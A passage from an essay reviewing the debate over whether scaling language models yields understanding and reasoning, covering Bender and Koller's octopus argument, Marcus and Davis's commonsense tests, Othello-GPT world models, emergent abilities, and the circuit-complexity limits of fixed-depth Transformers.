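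His reasoning combines the 2020 objections about layers and permanent learning. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to work out the basic ideas in earlier layers before it can use them for harder ones, and it may run out of layers. In his view, writing notes does not help, because on the next pass the notes are only more text to read and the model's parameters have not changed. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so if she could send her finished notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

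One commenter replied that written notes do remove the limit, because they carry conclusions from the last layers back to the first. A model could write explanations that its early layers can quickly interpret, and try another if one fails. Reinforcement learning could train it to do this, though perhaps inefficiently. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that automating AI research might not require learning so many new concepts, since the field's main ideas are already in the training data.

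The disagreement depends on whether even the best explanation can make such an idea understandable in a single pass. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment. He also set aside systems that keep retraining a model on new data, since the learning would then come from the retraining and not from imitation. His argument therefore does not rule out that a Transformer could keep learning if a developer kept retraining it.

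## The case that predicting text does not produce understanding

While Byrnes objected to the computation inside a Transformer, other critics objected to its training data, which they thought could teach a model how words go together but not what they refer to. Two linguists based this argument on a definition of meaning, Marcus and Davis on test questions, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, on what he thought text leaves out.

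### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) begins by separating form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning connects form to something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of things speakers want to get across, then meaning is a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

made up of pairs $(e, i)$. To understand an expression $e$ is to work out the intent $i$ behind it. When somebody says "Open the window!", for example, the listener has to work out which window. A language model's training text contains only the $e$ half of each pair. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded that such a model cannot learn $M$ even in principle, however much text it has.

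They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

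In the catapult episode, A found the reply meaningful because she assumed that a person had sent it, so a fluent conversation is weak evidence that the other party understands. The story also shows that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from several objects placed in front of it.

The bear episode is less convincing. The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people, who had apparently never discussed fighting bears. GPT-3's training text contained far more about bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller replied that the amount doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner could avoid memorising without understanding in their sense. For example, it could find Gwern's general procedure for addition without ever having counted real objects.

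In their arithmetic example, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times and never got eight. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced before the paper appeared at a conference that July, added two-digit numbers perfectly when its prompt contained examples.

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then asking it to run a program. They considered the request absurd, because the model had seen only code and never the results of running it. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. They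 did not explain why a model could not learn to interpret them by itself. Working out what the code does helps a model predict the expected output in a test. Ordinary text also contains worked sums, recipes with their results and questions with their answers, so it carries some of the information that the argument assumes is missing.

Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second interpretation preserves their claim about meaning but makes it less relevant to what scaling can achieve, because a model might then do a great deal of intellectual work without understanding in their sense. They also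 expected that language models might become important parts of a system that did understand.

### A teaspoon of grape juice

Marcus and Davis looked for failures instead of arguing that they must exist. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests behind their August article. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran nearly all of the roughly 80 distinct prompts at two settings, one where GPT-3 always gave its most probable continuation and one that added some randomness.

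They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that the game handled well and kept no record of them. The list therefore shows that GPT-3 could fail at common sense, but not how often it did.

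In Marcus and Davis's best-known test of GPT-3, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." This can be defended as a prediction of text, because a story that mentions a mistaken ingredient and a blocked nose usually ends in poisoning. When bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant replaced the grape juice, GPT-3's most probable ending put the drinker in hospital. Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes, but GPT-3's endings may have depended mostly on the story's structure and little on which substance the person drank.

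In another test, the host of a dinner party has to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow. At the first setting, GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. At the second, it sensibly proposed taking the table apart. A person who understood the problem would not propose both. But if a model gives good and bad answers to the same question, the bad answer alone doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

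Readers soon found that GPT-3's answers depended on how a question was framed. Marcus had published a similar list of GPT-2's failures in January 2020. The post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* put questions from that list to GPT-3 in the form of a conversation with Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as a very smart man who answers correctly. GPT-3 answered them all well.

### LeCun's aeroplane

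LeCun criticised GPT-3 in a Facebook post on 27 October 2020. Nabla, a healthcare company, had tried GPT-3 on medical tasks, and in one exchange the model told a mock patient to commit suicide, according to Futurism's *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3*. LeCun wrote that GPT-3 "doesn't have any knowledge of how the world actually works", as quoted in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*. He said it seemed to have only the background knowledge present in the statistics of text, and that this knowledge was shallow. Boing Boing's *Facebook AI scientist has a good take on GPT-3* (2020) highlighted his comparison of scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. The aeroplanes might set records, he argued, but a trip to the moon needs a different kind of machine.

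The comparison is a fair warning that steady progress on one measure may not lead to the goal, but it gives no reason to think that language models are in that position. That reason has to come from the claim about text, and LeCun conceded that text carries some knowledge of the world. How much it carries, and how much of that a model can extract, are empirical questions.

### Fixed examples and unfixed causes

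In June 2022 Scott Alexander used Marcus's lists to argue that scale removes such failures. In *My Bet*, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. GPT-2 had added one trophy to two and got five, whereas the newer model got three. On six prompts from the August 2020 article, Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 points.

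Alexander thought some of the remaining errors looked like reasonable predictions. For example, GPT-3 completed a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, and speaking fluent "..." with "Spanish". This was reasonable because few Americans say in English that they speak English. When Alexander asked for the probable first language of a person from Trenton, GPT-3 answered correctly.

OpenAI might also have corrected known failures by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had raised this suspicion in March, after GPT-3 began giving the same sensible answer every time to a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, where its earlier answers had been varied nonsense. Alexander therefore tried a similar new example alongside each old one and found no sign of corrections by hand.

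In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models were more likely to give a right answer, but saw no sign that they had acquired "cognitive models of the world". He said they had more data about how people use words, so tripping them up might take three paragraphs instead of one. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many errors in GPT-4 within a day, but Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed.

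Davis then reran the whole set. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reported 40 successes in 80 tests, or 50%, up from 45% in 2020. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. In a problem where six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 model gave the correct answer, seven, but the 2022 model gave five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could not have noticed any decline.

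Their criticism of Alexander's method is sound, but their own comparison is too weak to show that progress had stalled. Chance could easily produce a 5-point difference in samples this small, so the true improvement could have been zero or well over 10 points. Their marking had also become stricter. In 2020 they did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, but in 2022 they marked one answer as flawed mainly for doing so. They failed another answer that sensibly suggested a diner ask the waiter for a spoon, because it then mentioned a fork or a straw as alternatives.

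The more important disagreement was over what GPT-3's mistakes showed. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander argued that a brain might build its model of the world out of layers of pattern-matching, with the ability appearing gradually as the layers deepen. A five-year-old scored 73% on Marcus's questions and GPT-3 scored 63%, yet nobody concludes from the child's mistakes that five-year-olds lack some component that adults have. Alexander thought this account of the brain had a close to even chance of being right, and argued only that GPT-3's mistakes had not ruled it out.

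Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never claimed proof, but that the failures, after a very expensive trial of scaling, were evidence that researchers should consider other approaches. He gave a 90% probability that AI needs a paradigm shift, compared with Alexander's 60%, and an 80% probability that it needs explicit symbol manipulation. He said he would change his mind if a GPT-10 that was only a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

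Looking inside a network is a better test of whether it understands text than listing its wrong answers. Such lists were unlikely to settle the question, because any imperfect language model gives some wrong answers, whether it has a poor model of the world or none at all.

### A board inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations*, published in late 2022. They trained an 8-layer GPT, which they called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello, a board game in which a player places a disc and flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between it and another of the player's own. The model was given each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, so it was in much the same position as the octopus.

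Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times. Memory could not explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a new model after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made almost no mistakes on games with that opening.

They next trained probes, small networks that predict the state of each square from the model's internal vectors. The probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when they used vectors from an untrained model. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the vectors mid-game to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach.

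Simple linear probes had failed, which raised the doubt that the more complex probes might be working out the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that linear probes work well if they look for "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead of black and white. The model had represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

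So a network trained only to predict sequences can learn more than surface statistics, because it can build and use a model of what produced the sequences. Othello-GPT still doesn't meet Bender and Koller's definition, because nothing connects its model of the board to any physical board.

Later work showed that such models can be patchy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, reported that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on taxi routes through New York. The Transformers nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly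 100% to 67%. In a 2025 follow-up, a Transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. After it was fine-tuned to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense and changed from one sample to another.

These results make Marcus's complaint more precise. A model can predict almost perfectly on familiar cases while having a wrong picture of the world, and the errors appear only when conditions change. But in Vafa and colleagues' tests, Transformers trained on random Othello games or random routes recovered the underlying structure better than ones trained on championship games or sensible routes. Random play reaches strange positions that experts avoid. This supports Gwern's view that varied data pushes a network to learn general rules, but it also suggests that human writing, which mostly describes normal situations, may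 leave gaps in what a model learns.

### From text to robots

Developers now train leading models on images and other data as well as text, and add reinforcement learning. Bender and Koller's strict argument therefore no longer applies to these models. Bender and Koller excluded such systems from their argument, writing that a system could conceivably learn meaning from form combined with data that grounds it, such as photographs. Marcus's test is also now hard to apply, because no current model is just a bigger GPT-3.

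LeCun's claim about the physical world is easier to test, since a language model can now operate a robot. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera on its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish after being told it was fragile.

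The models seem able to work out what a task requires but often can't carry it out. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how the earlier GPT-6 Astra performed on a different set of 42 simulated tasks. It did very well at those that call for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The models have even more difficulty with longer jobs. Robots' Last Exam, a test from late November 2026, includes 16 complete workflows in places like cafés and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them with free-floating grippers. None of the nine models completed any when they had to work through a simulated robot's body.

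Poor understanding of physics is only one possible cause. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. The software connecting the model to the robot also matters. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong also describes, new control software let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the speed of real robotic arms. With no change to the model, Astra went from standing three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts to doing so in all 10.

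A model that can plan a route through a warehouse has some usable knowledge of how the world works, so LeCun's 2020 statement is too strong for today's models. A narrower version is still plausible: text and images contain little about force, touch and the timing of movements, and models are weakest where those matter. That would limit general intelligence if the term includes physical work, but it would matter much less under the definition most people in the debate used, which concerns intellectual work.

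LeCun still thinks the method is wrong, not just the data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence to build his alternative, which makes more abstract predictions and learns from video and other sensor data. In his view, predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee. If he is right, today's models will gain much less from added video and robot data than his design would from the same data. If the main problem is missing data, today's models should get better at handling dishes as developers collect more of that data.

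## Do new abilities appear as models grow?

Everyone in the 2020 debate expected a larger GPT to do better on tests. They disagreed about whether it would also do anything fundamentally new, and part of the disagreement was about what "new" means. It can mean that a score jumps suddenly instead of rising gradually, that no smaller model has the ability, however it is tested, or that the larger model reaches its answers by a different internal method. One can happen without the others. For example, a score can jump while the underlying skill grows steadily, and a network could switch methods without its scores visibly changing.

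### GPT-3's arithmetic

Both sides accepted that the ability to do arithmetic jumped as GPT-3 models grew. Nostalgebraist, who thought that larger models mostly made fewer mistakes, knew of no other exception in July 2021. Brown and colleagues gave each of their eight models 2,000 random problems of each type, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. The table gives the percentage correct.

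| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase, two-digit addition improved by only 10 points. The next doubling added 44.

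The jumps in the other columns look abrupt partly because of the model sizes tested. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is two or three times as large as the one before, but the last is 13 times as large. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the last two models, and without a model of intermediate size, nobody can tell how steep the rise was.

GPT-3 probably didn't memorise its arithmetic answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they may have missed some. But GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating.

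The smaller models had a little of this skill too. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems right, while a program that always answered 999 would get about two.

Other abilities improved more gradually. People's accuracy at telling the models' short news articles from real ones fell from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

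### Who was the second president?

Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by another OpenAI team (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues), examined the probabilities behind such answers. The team asked models of the GPT-3 family for 6 times 4. The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to give more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with high probability.

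The team also asked the models who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only still larger ones got both right. In both experiments, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly with size, but the team also saw "phases of learning", so the same graphs supported either side.

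According to a caption on the graph, models understood the order of presidents at 3 billion parameters. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist doubted that such a basic fact needed so large a model, and tried a different prompt, a plain list of presidents with their dates in office, from Washington to Trump. At the start of each name, nostalgebraist recorded which tokens the model gave the highest probabilities. The smaller GPT-2 models gave the right name a low probability, but often ranked it in the top ten of about 50,000 tokens. Nostalgebraist never finished this part of the essay, but probably meant to argue that finer measurements show continuous progress where coarse ones show stages.

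The retest is weaker evidence than it looks because it counted only the first token of each name, and many presidents were called James, John or William. A model that could only produce common American first names would often have had the right one in its top ten. Reciting a famous list is also easier than working out what "second" refers to. Still, the retest is a fair reason not to conclude from one bad answer that a model lacks a piece of knowledge.

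### Counting the jumps

By 2022 arithmetic was no longer the only example. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice they looked for performance that stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that under such definitions, researchers who had only ever trained large models could not tell which abilities were emergent, even though the large models would be exactly the same.

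Wei and colleagues applied their criterion to BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many researchers. They compared GPT-3 with two families of Google models, LaMDA (up to 137 billion parameters) and PaLM (up to 540 billion). Two team members sorted the tasks by hand, because any rule for what counts as "near chance" would be partly arbitrary.

| Pattern as models grow | Number of tasks |
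|---|---|
| Jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Jump only with PaLM | 42 |
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to size | 40 |

Performance jumped on about a third of the tasks, and Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which ones. Arithmetic tasks showed jumps less often than they expected, and several of the simplest ones improved smoothly. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports 137 emergent abilities across BIG-bench and other tests.

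BIG-bench's creators had their own measure, called breakthroughness, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. If $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the scores in order of model size, and the best score comes from a larger model than the worst, then

$$B = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

$B$ is 7 when eight models improve in seven equal steps, and it is large when one or two steps bring nearly all of the improvement, because the median step is then tiny. For GPT-3's family, $B$ is about 6 on the science questions of OpenBookQA, 33 on two-digit addition and 321 on three-digit addition. The 13-fold gap in size between GPT-3 and the next-largest model inflates the last figure, because the formula doesn't account for the distance between model sizes.

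One of the jumps bears on the argument between nostalgebraist and dxu over whether a flat curve means that a design has reached its limit. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on WiC, the test of word meanings, and its scores had stayed flat up to 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues blamed its one-directional reading and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also read in only one direction, but it used about eight times as much computing and scored above chance. The flat curve therefore did not mean that the design had reached its limit on this test.

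The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both bigger models, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text may have been better, with more code and more languages. At first, fine-tuning models to follow instructions seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar results from a different type of Transformer with 11 billion.

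### When the scoring rule makes the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

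| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves at every step, but a graph of the last column is almost flat at first and then rises suddenly. Janus used this calculation in 2021 to argue that a more reliable model can gain a new ability, and Schaeffer and colleagues later used it to argue that no sudden change had occurred.

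They supported the argument by scoring addition problems differently. According to Quanta Magazine, under the new scoring larger models came progressively closer to the correct sequence of digits, with no sudden change. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better but that nothing suggests the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

Wei and colleagues had already found something similar when they measured the loss on the correct answer for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. The loss was falling even among models small enough to score at chance, so the smaller models were improving even though their scores did not show it.

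The published scores suggest that the scoring rule explains much of GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition, but not all of it. If every answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently, the scores imply an accuracy per digit of 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% for GPT-3. These figures are approximate, because carrying makes the digits depend on one another and some answers have four digits. Accuracy per digit rises much more gradually than accuracy on whole answers, but it still starts to climb faster at the same model size. It rises about 10 points over the first 54-fold increase in size and 23 points over the next doubling.

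### Jumps that survive a finer score

An all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a sum with two of its three digits correct is still wrong. A jump in that score is therefore just as important even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about its cause.

Some jumps also remain when partly correct answers get credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, using every measure BIG-bench offered, and the jumps appeared under all of them. Many of their other examples were multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long string of tokens right.

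*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, examines multiple-choice tests more closely. The team tested models at many points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score. For a single question, the Brier score is

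$$b = \sum_{k} (p_k - a_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$, and $a_k$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. The score for a whole test is the average of $b$ over its questions. A model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores 0.75, and a perfect one scores 0. Both measures can register small improvements that accuracy would miss. Yet all three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Models of different sizes crossed this threshold at about the same loss, so size mattered because it lowered the loss.

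This is close to Gwern's view that abilities follow from better prediction. That view cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but was worse at formal logic. The threshold may also just reflect the test format. Models have to answer with the letter of the right option, so a model could know many of the answers and still score at chance until it learned to match letters to options. Its higher score would then come from learning how to take the test, which is the complaint nostalgebraist had earlier made about prompting.

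Luck in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* compares small models that differ only in their random starting point. On the same counting and addition tasks, some series of models improve suddenly as they grow and others improve steadily. Brown and colleagues reported one model at each size, so their results cannot show whether a second GPT-3 family would have learned to add at the same size.

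### New mechanisms inside the network

Scores alone, even fine-grained ones, cannot show whether a large model works differently inside. The best-understood example of a new mechanism is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a passage has already mentioned "Marie Curie", the head makes "Curie" more likely the next time "Marie" appears. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, so a single-layer model cannot form one.

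In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a passage to predict later ones. Gwern had guessed that a new mechanism might abruptly bring a new ability in this way when a network stops memorising sums and learns to add.

But the change happened during training, in models far smaller than GPT-3. This shows that gradual training can produce an abrupt reorganisation, but leaves open whether a model with 175 billion parameters contains mechanisms that one with 13 billion lacks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) has the same limit, since it reports abrupt changes in small Transformers and treats GPT-3's new abilities as a larger-scale parallel. The parallel is plausible, but nobody has traced GPT-3's jump in accuracy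 on addition problems to a particular mechanism.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) sets a higher standard by distinguishing emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which means solving a broad range of problems with simplified internal descriptions that omit unnecessary detail. A pocket calculator has many capabilities, but only because engineers built in an efficient method for each function. The paper concludes that language models have at best shown emergent capability. By this standard, even a long list of sudden gains would not be evidence of general intelligence, because each gain could rest on its own narrow method.

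### Forecasting a jump

If the progress underlying a sudden jump in score is gradual, it should be possible to predict the jump. Wei and colleagues could not do this from their loss curves, which kept falling without showing when the score would start to rise.

The problem matters to developers because they use small models to decide how to train large ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that such experiments are not always reliable. On some tests, only models trained with a lot of computing power beat chance, so developers can't use the accuracy of small models to predict that of large ones. Using a continuous measure instead of accuracy, such as the loss on the right answer, makes predictions more reliable, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. Developers still have to know what loss corresponds to a useful score.

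Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial way to predict when abilities will appear in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning on a task let smaller models beat chance, and the more training examples the researchers used, the smaller those models could be. They used this pattern to estimate when models would beat chance without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would succeed. That would help a company plan its next model, but it covers a much smaller jump than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

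The experiment is also close to the test nostalgebraist had asked for, in which the model learns from training what counts as success. Models that seemed to have no ability when prompted showed some after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught them part of the skill, so this does not prove that they had it all along.

### Which expectations held up

dxu was right that scores can stay flat and then jump as models grow, and nostalgebraist was wrong to expect this almost only in arithmetic. The results also fit Gwern's expectation that further scaling would bring abilities nobody could list beforehand. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still calls the suddenness of these abilities contested, but the dispute is mainly about whether the abilities underlying the scores also appear suddenly.

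If "new" means that no smaller model shows any sign of the ability under any test, nostalgebraist has the better case. Traces of large models' abilities keep turning up in smaller ones with finer scoring, better prompts and fine-tuning, and better training data changes the size at which an ability appears. The main counterevidence is the results on MMLU and C-Eval. But these traces do not support nostalgebraist's further prediction that larger models would remain "banal". A model that gets 1,600 of 2,000 sums right can nearly do arithmetic in a useful sense, even if a smaller model already gets 18 right.

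Evidence about internal mechanisms favours Gwern's view that networks can learn new methods, but it comes only from small models where researchers can follow the change. It also gives Byrnes some support, because the number of layers can determine which methods a Transformer can learn. For example, a one-layer model cannot form an induction head however wide it is.

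## Does a fixed number of layers limit reasoning?

GPT-3 runs every token through the same 96 layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation. Byrnes suspected in 2020 that this would keep a model from computing for longer on a harder problem. Theorists have since worked out fairly precisely what a Transformer can compute in one pass, and how writing down intermediate steps changes that.

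### What one pass cannot compute

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved the earliest limits. It simplified attention so that each head attends only to the position that matches best. A Transformer of this kind cannot tell whether a long string of ones and zeros has an even number of ones, or whether a string of brackets is properly closed. Hahn proved this by fixing a small share of the symbols so that the heads attended to them. The output then depended on only a few of the remaining symbols, however long the string was. But flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is even, so the model must get some strings wrong.

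Real Transformers spread their attention over many positions. For these, Hahn could show only that each symbol's influence shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model becomes less sure of its answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then constructed a Transformer that perfectly distinguishes odd counts from even ones. They kept its confidence high with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models also use.

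A more general limit has held up better. Roughly, a Transformer does a lot of work in parallel but little in sequence, so it struggles when each step depends on the one before. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this precise. If the number of layers stays fixed as the number of input tokens $n$ grows, and each number inside the model has at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$, then the model can solve in one pass only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of $n$, where each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold.

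*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why the two match. An attention head averages numbers across positions, and a few layers of threshold gates can do the same. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be converted into a circuit with a fixed number of layers of gates. The assumption about bits matters little in practice, since *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for far higher precision than real models use.

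This limits reasoning only if important problems are outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most computer scientists think many are, but nobody has proved it for any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. The theorem also concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. GPT-3's input has a maximum length, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't rule out anything for GPT-3.

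Even so, Merrill and Sabharwal saw a possible weakness in scaling. Developers can train Transformers on enormous amounts of text because the computation runs in parallel, but any equally parallel design will probably have similar limits.

### Following five balls

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a simple task of this kind. Five balls are in a row, somebody swaps them two at a time, and the model has to predict where one of them ends up.

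| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Swap positions 4 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Ball 5 ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in position 1. Tracking a light switch is easier, because only the number of flips matters and a model can count them all at once.

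With five or more objects, the swap task is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a larger class where circuits can get slowly deeper as the input grows. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are different, as nearly everyone believes, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow every sequence of swaps in one pass. Merrill and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises in tracking variables through a computer program, or chess pieces when the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares. In their experiments, a simple recurrent network from the same family as the LSTM learned the task with a single layer, while Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

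### How far 96 layers go

A network with 96 layers can follow more than 96 swaps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into a formula. A Transformer can do the swap task, or any other task that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states, on inputs of length $n$ if its number of layers is

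$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

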